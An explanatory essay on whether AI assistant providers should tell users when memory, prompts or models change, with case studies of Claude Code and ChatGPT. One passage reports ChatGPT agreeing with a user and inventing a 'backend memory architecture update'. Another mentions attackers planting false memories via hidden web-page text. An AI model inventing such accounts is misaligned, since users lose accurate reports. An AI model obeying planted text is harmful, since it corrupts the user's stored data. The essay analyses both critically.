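# Should users be told when an AI assistant's memory changes?

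## What an assistant remembers and how a reply is built from it

An AI assistant is a consumer product built on a language model, a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. The best-known assistants are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. At first, these products kept nothing from earlier conversations. Now they can carry information, such as a user's job or the tone she likes in an email, into later conversations. This stored information is called memory.

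The company that runs an assistant, its provider, can change the assistant's memory, how the assistant draws on it, the standing instructions behind every chat, and the model itself. Users hear about some of these changes but not others. Whether providers should have to tell them is partly a legal question and partly a practical one, and both depend on how a remembered fact gets into a reply.

### Memory reaches the model as text

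A model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights then stay fixed, even as users chat with the model, until the provider releases a new version. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use personal chats to improve its models if the user leaves a certain setting on. But this training produces one model for everybody rather than a separate copy for each user with details of her life stored in the weights.

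So any information the model uses about a particular person reaches it as text. Each time the model writes a reply, the surrounding software passes it the user's message and other material that the provider's system has selected. Together, these are called the context.

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of ChatGPT's current memory system, compares two replies to the same question. A diver asks what to buy in order to use TTL, a kind of automatic flash metering, with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT produces a generic checklist of strobes, cables and converters and leaves the diver to work out what fits. With a few remembered lines about the diver's equipment, it names the camera, housing and two strobes, and recommends one particular trigger.

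### Assembling one reply

When a user sends a question, the software assembles the context before the model starts to reply. The order and format vary between products, and providers do not fully document either, but the components are fairly standard.

The system prompt usually comes first. It holds the provider's standing instructions to the model on matters such as tone, available tools and what to refuse, and the user does not normally see it. Many assistants also let users write their own instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI raised the limit on these custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for paying users (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026).

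Saved memories come next. They are single entries about the user, which she can usually list and delete. She may have asked for an entry, or the assistant may have written it unprompted. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT had written most of the 2,050 entries unprompted.

A synthesised memory is a summary of the user that a background process writes from many chats and rewrites as more chats come in. A saved memory is meant to stay the same until someone edits or deletes it, but OpenAI warns that what ChatGPT has picked up from past chats may change whenever the system updates what it treats as worth keeping.

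The software may then add passages from past chats. Years of conversation would be too long to include whole, so the software searches for the parts relevant to the new question. Anthropic uses a technique called retrieval-augmented generation for this. In a typical version, the software compares the request with stored passages, ranks them by how well they match, and copies only the best few into the context. The search doesn't always run. ChatGPT, for example, looks for relevant context only when that is likely to improve the response.

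The context can also include material from files and connected apps. ChatGPT can use documents in the user's library and email in Gmail, and Gemini can use Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube.

The last parts are the current conversation so far and then the user's new message. Text that enters a conversation tends to stay there. Google says in its help pages that if a user switches off Gemini's personalisation halfway through a chat, Gemini can still use the earlier parts of that chat as context.

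A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to remove earlier material, which is called pruning. It might drop the oldest messages or replace them with a short summary. Providers may also prune before the window is full to save time or money. According to OpenAI's changelog, ChatGPT turns any paste of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment, partly so that large pastes do not use up the whole window. After pruning, the screen may still show messages that the model no longer receives, such as a remark the user made two hours ago.

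Everything in the context other than the current message affects the reply, as do the settings and the choice of model. We call all of these conditioning.

### A vegetarian asks for a dinner plan

A user mentioned in passing months ago that she is vegetarian, and today she asks for a week of dinners in a new chat. OpenAI uses a similar example to explain how it tests memory, in which testers check whether meal suggestions suit a vegetarian user.

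Three things could have happened to her remark in the meantime.

| What happened to the entry | Text about her diet in the context | Likely reply | What is in storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory holds it and the software includes it | "The user is vegetarian." | Lentil curry, mushroom risotto, an aubergine bake | The entry |
| A background rewrite dropped it | None | A general plan, probably with chicken or fish on some nights | No entry |
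| Memory holds it but the search step missed it | None | The same general plan | The entry, unchanged |

In the second and third cases, the model receives nothing about her diet, so the two replies will look alike. Neither comes with an error message, because a plan with chicken is a sensible answer to the question as the model received it. She will probably notice the chicken but may miss the chicken stock in the risotto.

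The remedies differ, though. If a rewrite dropped the entry, she has to tell the assistant about her diet again. If the search missed it, the entry is still stored, and she would do better to mention her diet in the request or move it into her custom instructions.

Real products are more complicated than the table because the same fact can be stored in several places. A rewrite might drop "vegetarian" from the summary while the original chat stays in her history, where a later search could still find it. This also makes deletion tedious. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete it from the memory summary and the saved memories, and then from any chats, files and connected apps that contain it. Google likewise asks Gemini users to both disconnect the app and delete the past chats, because Gemini may still find the fact in whichever one is left.

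The model can also receive the entry and fail to act on it. OpenAI's own test results, as Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives them, put ChatGPT's success at following preferences at 55.3% in 2025 and 71.3% in 2026. Those figures do not show where the remaining failures arise. Some arithmetic suggests how they might add up. For a preference to take effect, the system has to keep it, then select it, then follow it:

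P(success) = P(kept) × P(selected, if kept) × P(followed, if selected)

If each step worked nine times in ten, the whole chain would work about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), which is close to the 2026 result. The nine-in-ten rate is invented, and the real rates may vary considerably between steps. But a system can be fairly reliable at every step and still suggest a chicken dinner to a vegetarian more than a quarter of the time, even if nobody has changed anything. A user therefore can't infer from a bad reply that the assistant's memory has changed.

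### How ChatGPT's memory developed

OpenAI describes three stages in the development of ChatGPT's memory, beginning with saved memories in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote an entry only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI now compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The saved entries also became outdated.

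In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to past chats as well as the saved list. It did this with the first version of a background process it calls "dreaming", which reads across many conversations and curates memories without the user asking. For the next year this process supplemented the saved list, but OpenAI did not consider it good enough to use without the list.

The third stage began on 4 June 2026, when OpenAI started moving paying subscribers in the United States to a system built on a newer version of dreaming. Other countries and the free plans were to follow. Memory now updates automatically, though users can return to the old list in their settings where that option is available. OpenAI also cut the computing needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer them synthesised memory.

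OpenAI illustrates the case for constantly rewriting memory with a user who tells ChatGPT that she is in Singapore and wants dinner. Weeks later, back home in California, she asks for take-out that is still open, and an assistant with a stale memory recommends places in Singapore. Under the new system, the entry "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Accuracy on test questions where the passage of time affects the right answer rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, and recall of facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%.

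These are large gains, and most users would presumably welcome the Singapore edit without wanting to be told about it. But the same process also selects which details are important enough to keep. The design allows it to drop a dietary preference, as in the second row of the table. OpenAI gives no example of this, and its test scores don't measure how often it happens.

### What the user can look up

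One of the two main places ChatGPT users can check is the memory summary, a written overview of the user. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the summary groups its contents under headings like work, hobbies, travel and education. Users can type a correction or highlight a passage and fix it. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a subject but doesn't delete the source. Since 12 June 2026, they have been able to delete the memories in the summary and turn memory off in one step. Their old chats remain, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if they turn memory back on.

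OpenAI says the summary is a high-level view that may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. Our vegetarian could read the whole page, find no mention of her diet, and still not know whether ChatGPT remembers it. She can ask ChatGPT directly, but the software selects the context for that answer as it does for any other reply.

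The other place is the Sources panel, which may appear under a reply when ChatGPT has used personal context. It can list the past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email that contributed. OpenAI cautions that it may not show every factor that shaped the response. The panel is also designed to list only what went into a reply, so if the search step missed her diet, the panel will not show the omission. For some accounts, the old saved-memory list has a version history, which would be a better tool for finding a lost entry.

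Switching Memory off does not quite end the matter either, since OpenAI keeps limited safety uses of context for rare, high-risk situations.

### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic has moved in roughly the opposite direction from OpenAI. Claude's older memory system kept a summary of the user's chats, updated it every 24 hours, and supplied it to each new conversation outside a project. In the current version, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves separate topics during the chat, and the user can open, edit or delete each one. Some Enterprise customers still have the older system.

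Claude searches past chats through a separate function, and each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, a visible step in which the model uses software to fetch something. In September 2025, before Claude's current memory launched, the programmer Simon Willison welcomed this because it let users see exactly when Claude was retrieving old material. He contrasted it with ChatGPT's memory, which he had complained about that May.

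Claude might treat the vegetarian differently from the start, because by default it does not store sensitive subjects such as health or religious belief. An optional setting lets it store them. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude can then take into account when it suggests recipes. Anthropic does not say whether a vegetarian diet counts as sensitive. That might depend on whether she gave a medical or religious reason for it.

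Gemini works from custom instructions, past chats and connected Google apps. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, it determines for each prompt whether any of these could help. Google promises only that Gemini "will try" to reference or explain what it used. An older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of something to save. It also warns that the label showing users when Gemini used their saved information is occasionally wrong.

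In November 2026 Google began rolling out its own memory summary for Gemini. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* that the summary sorts personal details into categories, lets users edit or remove them, and includes a history of changes to the memory. It is officially for adults in the United States with a paid plan, though Keverenge found it working on a free account abroad. A user who suspects that an entry has vanished can check the change history.

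### Four things that can change

The dinner plan might have gone wrong for any of four reasons, and a provider has a hand in all of them.

The stored content can change when an entry is added, removed or reworded, as when the Singapore trip is put into the past tense. This is the most obvious kind of memory change, and the only kind that a memory summary is designed to show.

The rule for writing and selecting memories can change without the user doing anything, as it did in OpenAI's switch in June 2026 and in Anthropic's. Anthropic's switch also changed what happens when a user deletes a chat. The older system removed the chat's material from the synthesis, while the current one keeps the memories Claude formed from the chat until the user deletes them individually. A new rule can also alter what is remembered. When Anthropic moved its users to the new system, it let them export their old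 memory until 9 September 2026, in case they thought Claude had forgotten something in the move.

The instructions can change. If a provider adds a system prompt instruction to write shorter meal plans and ask fewer questions, the assistant may stop asking about diets, even though the stored entries and the search haven't changed.

Finally, the model can change. On 12 June 2026 OpenAI retired its GPT-5.2 models from ChatGPT, and conversations that had used them continued on the corresponding GPT-5.5 model. Twelve days later it updated GPT-5.5 Instant under the same name, partly to make it better at carrying context across a conversation. In July it replaced the fallback model that users reach after hitting certain usage limits, which does not appear in the model menu. A new model can handle the same context differently. If the context includes "The user is vegetarian", the old model may have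 treated that as a firm rule, while the new one may treat it as a preference and suggest salmon on Friday.

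## What makes a change silent

A vegetarian who finds salmon in her meal plan can't work out from the plan which of those four things has changed, if any, so somebody would have to tell her. A change to memory or other conditioning is silent if the user did not make it herself and gets no timely message about it.

It can be hard to tell whether a change in a real product is silent. A provider may announce the change in a blog post that most users never open, announce it three weeks late, or say only on a help page that such changes can happen. It helps to sort these cases by what changed, who or what caused it, whom the provider told, and when.

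### Four questions

The first question is what changed. It may be a single item, such as the entry about a user's diet, or the mechanism, meaning the rule or process that writes, selects and removes items. OpenAI introduced a new mechanism in June 2026. When that mechanism later puts a user's Singapore trip into the past tense, the item changes but the mechanism does not. A user may know all about the mechanism and nothing about the edit, so the other questions need separate answers for each.

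The cause of a change doesn't affect whether it is silent, because the user is equally unaware of it in every case. The cause can be a provider's decision, a software fault, or an automatic process running as intended. It can also come from outside the company. An attacker might hide text in a web page that leads the assistant to save a false memory, or a court might intervene, as when one ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted. The cause does affect what the provider could have done, since a company can announce its own decision in advance but can't announce a fault it hasn't found. Calling a change silent only describes it, so objecting to the change requires a further argument.

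Most disputes are about whom the provider told. A notice has to reach the user and include what has changed or will change. A dialog box in the product can do both. A blog post can explain everything and still reach few people. A standing warning that memory can change, like the one on OpenAI's help page, doesn't indicate when a change has happened, so it gives users no reason to check their entries in any particular week. By contrast, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, displays a "Saved N memories" notice when it stores something. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), users have been able to click the file names in that notice to open the files since late March 2026.

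What counts as timely depends partly on the cause. A provider can give notice of a planned change before it takes effect, or at the latest as it does. For a fault, a fair clock starts when the provider finds it. That gives two intervals:

time in the dark = date users were told − date the change took effect

avoidable delay = date users were told − date the provider knew

With a deliberate change, the provider knew from the start, so all of the time in the dark was avoidable.

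### Claude Code in March and April 2026

The best-documented case is Claude Code, which reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands, often for hours in one session. In the spring of 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the cause was three changes it had made to the software around the models, not the models themselves. Each change affected different users at different times, so the overall effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

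The earliest change was to effort, a setting that controls how long the model reasons before it acts. In February Anthropic had set the default to high for its Opus 4.6 model, and some users then waited so long that the program appeared frozen. On 4 March it lowered the default to medium, which in its internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks.

Anthropic explained this change to users in a dialog inside the product and put the new default for Max and Team subscribers at the top of that day's release note, which NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, said the team tries to avoid changing settings on users' behalf. It therefore gave users a chance to opt out and displayed the effort level the first few times they opened the program.

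Even so, one user replied to Cherny that he had not known about the new default until output quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. He may have missed the dialog or clicked it away. Anthropic later added notices at startup and a more visible selector, but most users stayed on medium, perhaps because they liked the speed or had not taken in the notices.

It makes more sense to count users as notified when the product shows them a message in normal use than to require that they read and understood it, which a provider could never verify. By that standard, the effort change was not silent, though it still surprised some people. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April and called it the wrong tradeoff.

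### The pruning fault

The second change was to the context. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for earlier edits are available on later turns. It also caches the history, so each new message takes less computation. After a period of inactivity the cache expires, and the system has to process the whole history again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives Cherny's extreme example of a user returning to a session of 900,000 tokens (fragments of words), who could use a significant share of her usage allowance on one message.

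On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change to reduce this cost. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to drop the old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it dropped reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a follow-up while Claude was using a tool, the software dropped even the reasoning from the current turn.

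Claude kept working with less and less of a record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it repeat itself, forget things and pick odd tools. Constantly dropping parts of that record also made the cache ineffective, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits faster than expected.

It is hard to tell how many people this affected. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted eleven open sessions of the kind he leaves for an hour or more, and estimated that he spends more time prompting in these than in new ones. But Anthropic found that an unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which also helps explain why its own staff missed it. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of tests and daily use inside the company, and finding the cause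 took more than a week.

Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, 15 days after shipping it, and explained it publicly 13 days later. Users went 28 days without an explanation. Anthropic could not have warned them until it found the bug, which took at least part of the first 15 days. But it knew the cause by 10 April at the latest, so it could have told users at least 13 days sooner.

But the pruning was deliberate. Even if the code had worked as intended, Anthropic would still have removed reasoning from users' sessions without telling them, so all 28 days count when judging that decision.

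### The length limit

The third change came on 16 April, along with a new model, Opus 4.7. The model tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed that the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

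A 3% drop on one evaluation is weak evidence of how far the product had declined, and Anthropic adds that the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. But an individual user could hardly have noticed a drop of that size. Suppose, for example, that an assistant used to complete 80 tasks in 100 and now completes 77 or 78. A programmer who gives it ten tasks a day won't see the difference, and if she did, she would probably blame the new model.

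InfoQ quotes a commenter who wrote, "At least tell users when the system prompt has changed." Anthropic promised to test every prompt change more broadly and roll out risky ones more slowly. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, but it did not promise to announce each prompt change.

| Change | Took effect | Reversed or fixed | Days in effect | Days until Anthropic told users |
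|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium effort by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 | 0 |
| Pruning of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 | 28 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 | 7 |

### What the changelog recorded

On 26 March, Anthropic silently began clearing old reasoning from stale Claude Code sessions. A user who checked the changelog, which is unusually detailed, would not have found the change. The entries for the two versions released that day record that large token counts would now appear as "1.5m" instead of "1512.6k" and that the program would add a space after an image label, but they don't mention clearing old reasoning. The closest entry describes a new prompt that would nudge users who came back after 75 minutes or more to clear the session themselves.

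The entry for 10 April lists dozens of fixes but does not mention the pruning bug. It does include a fix for sessions that lost conversation context when users resumed them, but that fault had a different cause. A user wondering why her assistant had become forgetful could easily have settled on the wrong explanation. On 16 April Anthropic announced a new effort level for Opus 4.7 and many other things, but not the length limit.

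The record of the effort reversal is also incomplete. On 7 April Anthropic listed a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through an API key or certain cloud platforms. That list didn't include individual Pro and Max subscribers, and no entry over the next eleven days mentioned a new default for them. Yet according to Anthropic's explanation, all users were back on high effort or above by 23 April. Max subscribers apparently got no release note about this increase, although they had received one when their default was lowered.

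Users had no entry to point to, so some tried to measure the decline themselves. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. This is better evidence than a general impression, but outsiders' measurements can mislead. One similar analysis estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February. Cherny replied that Claude Code had also stopped displaying the model's reasoning, so the stored transcripts people were using to look for a decline would lack it even if the model had reasoned as much as before.

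### Messages that went to a different model

According to InfoQ, Reddit users also complained that Claude Code handed subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. ChatGPT users had made a similar complaint the previous September.

OpenAI had given some warning in that case. On 2 September 2025, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced plans to route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply. The blogger Reece (2025), who welcomed the plan, quotes the part that later caused the trouble, which was that OpenAI would do this "regardless of which model a person first selected".

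Later that month, paying users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some messages with a model they had not picked. Nield wrote in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the switching off and that it was not particularly clear when it happened. One subscriber called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. He said that the system worked message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

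The switching did not change users' memories, but the choice of model is part of the conditioning. OpenAI had announced the mechanism in general terms about four weeks before Turley's statement, but it did not notify users of individual switches. Telling users only when they ask is a poor substitute, because they have to suspect something first. The answer may also be about the wrong message. "Which model are you?" is not a sensitive question, so ChatGPT might send it to the default model and name that one, even though a different model wrote the reply that puzzled the user.

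### Memories that users reported missing

The evidence for the next case is much weaker. In early 2025, users wrote on OpenAI's forum that ChatGPT had lost their saved memories without warning. Robert Diamond's *Adverse Update* complains that OpenAI had removed the indicator showing how full a user's memory was, and that new information now overwrote old entries before users could save them. The letter begins with a line offering the text to copy and paste, so a chatbot probably wrote it, though Diamond may well have had the experience it describes.

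In another thread, *ChatGPT Suddenly Forgot Everything*, a user reports that new chats had stopped using earlier ones that day. Many replies agree, but some of their details suggest that nothing was deleted. One person could still open the memory list, but it had no effect on replies. Another got the memory back for a single chat by logging out and back in. Someone noticed an unexpected warning about the usage limit for o1, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and a later reply explained that o1 had no access to long-term memory. If ChatGPT was sending chats to o1, the entries were intact but the model never received them, as happens when a search misses the vegetarian's diet.

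Some posts say that a backend update on 5 February 2025 wiped users' ChatGPT memories. This story develops in the thread *Catastrophic Failures of ChatGpt that's creating major problems for users*. A user told ChatGPT that it was lying and that the major problems had started on 5 February. ChatGPT agreed and added that there had been a "backend memory architecture update" on that date. Later posts in the thread treat the update as a known event. But a model has no access to its provider's engineering records unless something puts them into its context, so ChatGPT's answer is not evidence of what OpenAI did.

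OpenAI did announce a memory change that week, but it was a 25% increase in the memory limit for Plus, Pro and Team users, as The Jerusalem Post reported. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Increases ChatGPT Memory Limit by 25%* (2025) dates the announcement to 6 February. The work behind this increase may have had side effects, but that is a guess. OpenAI does not seem to have given any account of a deletion. The testimony makes it likely that some users' assistants stopped using what they had stored and that nobody had warned those users, but it is still unclear whether a silent deletion took place.

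A fault later that year was better documented. On 6 November 2025, OpenAI posted on its status page that it was investigating missing ChatGPT memories. *Outage in OpenAI* (2025), from the status-page tracker IsDown, records the first update at 6:38 p.m. and another at 9:11 p.m. OpenAI then reported a partial recovery, but said people who had created memories during the incident might still have gaps. It later marked the problem as resolved. TechRadar's *ChatGPT memories are disappearing for some users*, apparently about the same episode, quotes a user whose entire saved-memory panel went blank after ChatGPT stored a recipe. When the article was written, OpenAI had not yet acknowledged a problem.

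Once the status page reported the fault, affected users who checked it could at least confirm that the fault was real. Users who didn't check could have found their memory list empty or shorter, with no explanation.

### Past context when Memory is off

Faults can also override a setting. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI ChatGPT* (2025) reports that for 33 minutes on 3 October 2025, features including Memory were missing from some organisations' ChatGPT workspaces or switched on against their settings.

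OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep using some context for safety when Memory is off, and in temporary chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes one such use. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs that a person might harm themselves or someone else. If a serious concern comes up in a later chat, ChatGPT can take the note into account. A request that looks harmless by itself may look different in light of what the user wrote earlier.

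OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not intend them for personalisation. It does not say explicitly that they work with Memory off, but its help page suggests they do.

The notes seem to make responses safer. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI built these tests to be difficult, so they don't show how often the notes matter in ordinary use. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests some contain mistakes. OpenAI describes no way for users to read or correct them.

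The public knows that such notes exist and roughly what they are for, but a user does not learn that ChatGPT has written one about her, or that it has affected a reply. Each use of the mechanism is therefore silent, though the mechanism may still be a good one.

### The announced replacement of June 2026

OpenAI was more open about the June 2026 memory replacement. It published a specific explanation of the new system on the day the rollout began, though a user who never reads OpenAI's blog and saw nothing in the app could still fairly object that nobody told her. By contrast, when Anthropic began pruning old reasoning, nothing it published that day mentioned the change.

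However, OpenAI describes no message that would tell the vegetarian that the later rewriting had dropped her diet from the summary. Under the definition, each such edit is silent, including those users would welcome, like the update to the Singapore trip. OpenAI designed the system for hundreds of millions of people, so silent edits must be extremely common, though most are probably harmless.

| Case | What changed | Cause | Whom the provider told | When | Silent? |
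|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's default effort, March 2026 | A setting | Provider's decision | Users, in a dialog and a release note | As it took effect | No |
| Claude Code's pruning, March 2026 | Old reasoning in the context | Provider's decision, made worse by a fault | The public | 28 days after shipping, 13 after the fix | Yes |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | The system prompt | Provider's decision | The public | 7 days after it took effect | Yes |
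| ChatGPT's safety routing, September 2025 | The model answering a message | Automatic process that the provider introduced | The public, in general terms; individual users only if they asked | Plan announced on 2 September; no message at each switch | Each switch, yes |
| Memory complaints, February 2025 | Unclear: stored entries or access to them | Unknown | Apparently nobody | No known notice | Unproven |
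| Missing ChatGPT memories, November 2025 | Stored entries or access to them | Fault | Anyone who checked the status page | During the incident, apparently after users had noticed | Yes, for users who did not check |
| ChatGPT's safety summaries, 2026 | Notes on earlier chats, available to later ones | Automatic process that the provider introduced | The public, in general terms | Described in May 2026; no message at each use | Each use, yes |
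| ChatGPT's memory replacement, June 2026 | The memory mechanism | Provider's decision | The public, in detail | The day the rollout began | No, though some users may have missed it |
| Later rewriting by the new memory | Individual memories | Automatic process | Nobody individually; users can check the summary | No message at each edit | Yes |

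## Forms of notice and the customs of software makers

The vegetarian can open ChatGPT's memory summary whenever she likes, but nothing prompts her to do so when a rewrite leaves out her diet. The summary is therefore not a notice, which would have to reach her without her looking for it.

Notice also differs from consent, where the provider asks first and the user can refuse. On 3 June 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on free users' recent conversations. In the EU, the UK and four other European countries, those users saw a prompt and had to turn the feature on. Elsewhere, anyone who already had memory enabled got the upgrade automatically and could switch it off only after finding out about it.

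An explanation gives the reasons for a change. Anthropic's account of the Claude Code problems in April 2026 was a long explanation that also served as a late notice. But a notice doesn't have to give reasons. The message "Your memory no longer includes your diet" would be enough for the vegetarian to put the entry back.

### Six forms

| Form | Whom it reaches | When | What it can include |
|---|---|---|---|
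| Public changelog | People who look it up | Any time after the provider posts the entry | Changes to the product, but nothing about one user's memory |
| Email | Account holders who open it, even if they rarely use the product | Before or after the change | General changes or details of one account |
| Message in the product | People who open the product | Before the change or as it takes effect | A few lines, often with a button to undo the change |
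| Marker on a reply | The person reading that reply | When a memory or setting has an effect | What went into the reply |
| Viewable memory with version history | People who open the settings page | After each edit | The exact old and new wording |
| Answer on request | People who already suspect something | After they ask | Whatever the model can see in its context, accurately or not |

Only the changelog is open to everyone, including journalists and researchers, but it can be tedious to read. OpenAI posted sixteen entries to ChatGPT's release notes for 29 September 2026 alone. In one of them, it wrote that usage allowances on the $200 Pro plan were "changing" and that affected users would get an email with the details. In another entry a month later, OpenAI cancelled what it called the "reduction" announced in that email. So subscribers learned from the email that their allowance was going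 down, which a reader of the September entry could not have known.

A message in the product can be better timed than a blog post. The June 2026 memory replacement reached users at different times, so a blog post on the first day would have described a system that a free user in Spain didn't have yet. OpenAI therefore promised a notice inside ChatGPT when the new memory became available to each user, much as Claude Code users saw a dialog about the effort setting.

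A marker appears next to the text it concerns. ChatGPT began showing past chats as sources to Plus and Pro subscribers in January 2026, and in May OpenAI extended the markers to all consumer plans and to saved memories and custom instructions. But a marker can't show what was left out, such as the vegetarian's diet.

Version history can fill that gap, but only for a user who already suspects that something has been lost. Some ChatGPT users have had version history for their saved memories since October 2025.

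Asking the assistant has the same weakness. Willison (2025), in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, describes asking ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large "Half Moon Bay" sign he hadn't requested. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before.

He could ask because the sign was in plain view. In another test, he had ChatGPT guess where a photo was taken, then realised that its memory of earlier chats could have included his home town, so he had to run the experiment again. Nothing in the picture or the question would have alerted someone less familiar with the product to the problem.

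### Changelogs and version numbers

Programmers had to solve a similar problem long before chatbots, because most programs depend on code that somebody else maintains and can change. One common solution is Keep a Changelog, a convention that the programmer Olivier Lacan first published in 2014. Projects that follow it keep a curated list of notable changes to each version, with the newest version first and a date for each release. The entries go under six headings: added, changed, deprecated, removed, fixed and security.

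The convention also warns that a changelog that lists only some changes can be as dangerous as no changelog, because readers will assume it is complete. Claude Code's March 2026 changelog fits this description well, since it has many small entries but doesn't mention the pruning.

GitHub co-founder Tom Preston-Werner devised semantic versioning, which puts a warning in the version number. A move from 2.3.1 to 2.3.2 means a bug fix, a move to 2.4.0 means a new feature that leaves existing uses intact, and a move to 3.0.0 means that programs relying on the old version may break. Once a version is out, the publisher must release any change under a new number.

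AI providers routinely break that last rule in their consumer products. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026 and again on 24 June without changing its name. The rest of the scheme would be hard to apply, because semantic versioning requires the publisher to declare what users can rely on, and a chatbot has no such specification. The May update, for example, reduced the use of bullet points in replies. Most people probably liked this, but it could have disrupted the routine of someone who pasted those bullets into slides every week.

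Developers who pay to build on OpenAI's models get somewhat better records. OpenAI dates the entries in its developer changelog, labels them as features or updates, and often names the model and the part of the service affected. But in one entry, OpenAI warns that it will regularly update the version behind a model name.

### Bug fixes and silent browser updates

Consumer software has looser customs. Many phone apps carry the same note with every update, some version of "bug fixes and performance improvements". Apple's App Store rules allow a generic description for simple bug fixes, security updates and performance improvements, but require developers to list more significant changes. Developers have to judge which changes are significant, so a company that considers a change minor can use the generic description.

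Web browsers go further and install updates without asking. Good evidence supports this practice. Duebendorfer and Frei (2009), in *Why Silent Updates Boost Security*, used Google's server logs to measure how quickly people moved to new versions of four browsers. Three weeks after a release, 97% of Chrome users had the latest version, compared with 85% for Firefox, 53% for Safari and 24% for Opera. Chrome updated silently, while Opera made users reinstall the whole browser. The browsers differed in other ways too, so silence may not account for the whole gap, but the gap is large enough that silence probably explains some of it.

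Speed matters because attackers can learn from a security fix where the flaw was, which puts anyone still on the old version in more danger than before. For the same reason, Google may withhold details of a Chrome vulnerability until most users have the fix. Chrome installs updates silently, but Google still publishes release notes.

This argument would cover some changes to an assistant's memory, but not the ordinary ones. If attackers had found a way to plant false memories through web pages, a provider would be right to close the hole first and describe it later. But if ChatGPT waits a day before removing the vegetarian's diet from its memory, the delay doesn't expose her to an attack, and telling her about the change doesn't help criminals. A security patch is also supposed to leave the browser working as it did, whereas a memory rewrite is supposed to change the replies.

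### What carmakers must be able to tell drivers

Cars receive software updates over the air, as phones do, and the law requires notice of them. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets common vehicle standards, took effect in January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024.

Before an over-the-air update runs, the carmaker must be able to inform the vehicle's user about:

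- the purpose of the update, which could include how critical it is and whether it is for a recall, safety or security
- any changes it makes to the vehicle's functions
- how long it should take
- any functions that may not work while it runs
- any instructions that help the user carry it out safely

Afterwards, the carmaker must be able to tell the user whether the update succeeded, what it changed, and whether the manual has changed too.

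Carmakers must have a working channel for informing users about updates, and the authorities check this before the car goes on sale. A carmaker applying for approval has to document how it can inform users before and after an update. It also has to keep its own records, which according to Zastrow (2021), a presentation for the carmaker Stellantis, include the purpose of each update, the functions it may affect, and confirmation that the company has tested it. An inspector can compare what a driver was told with these records.

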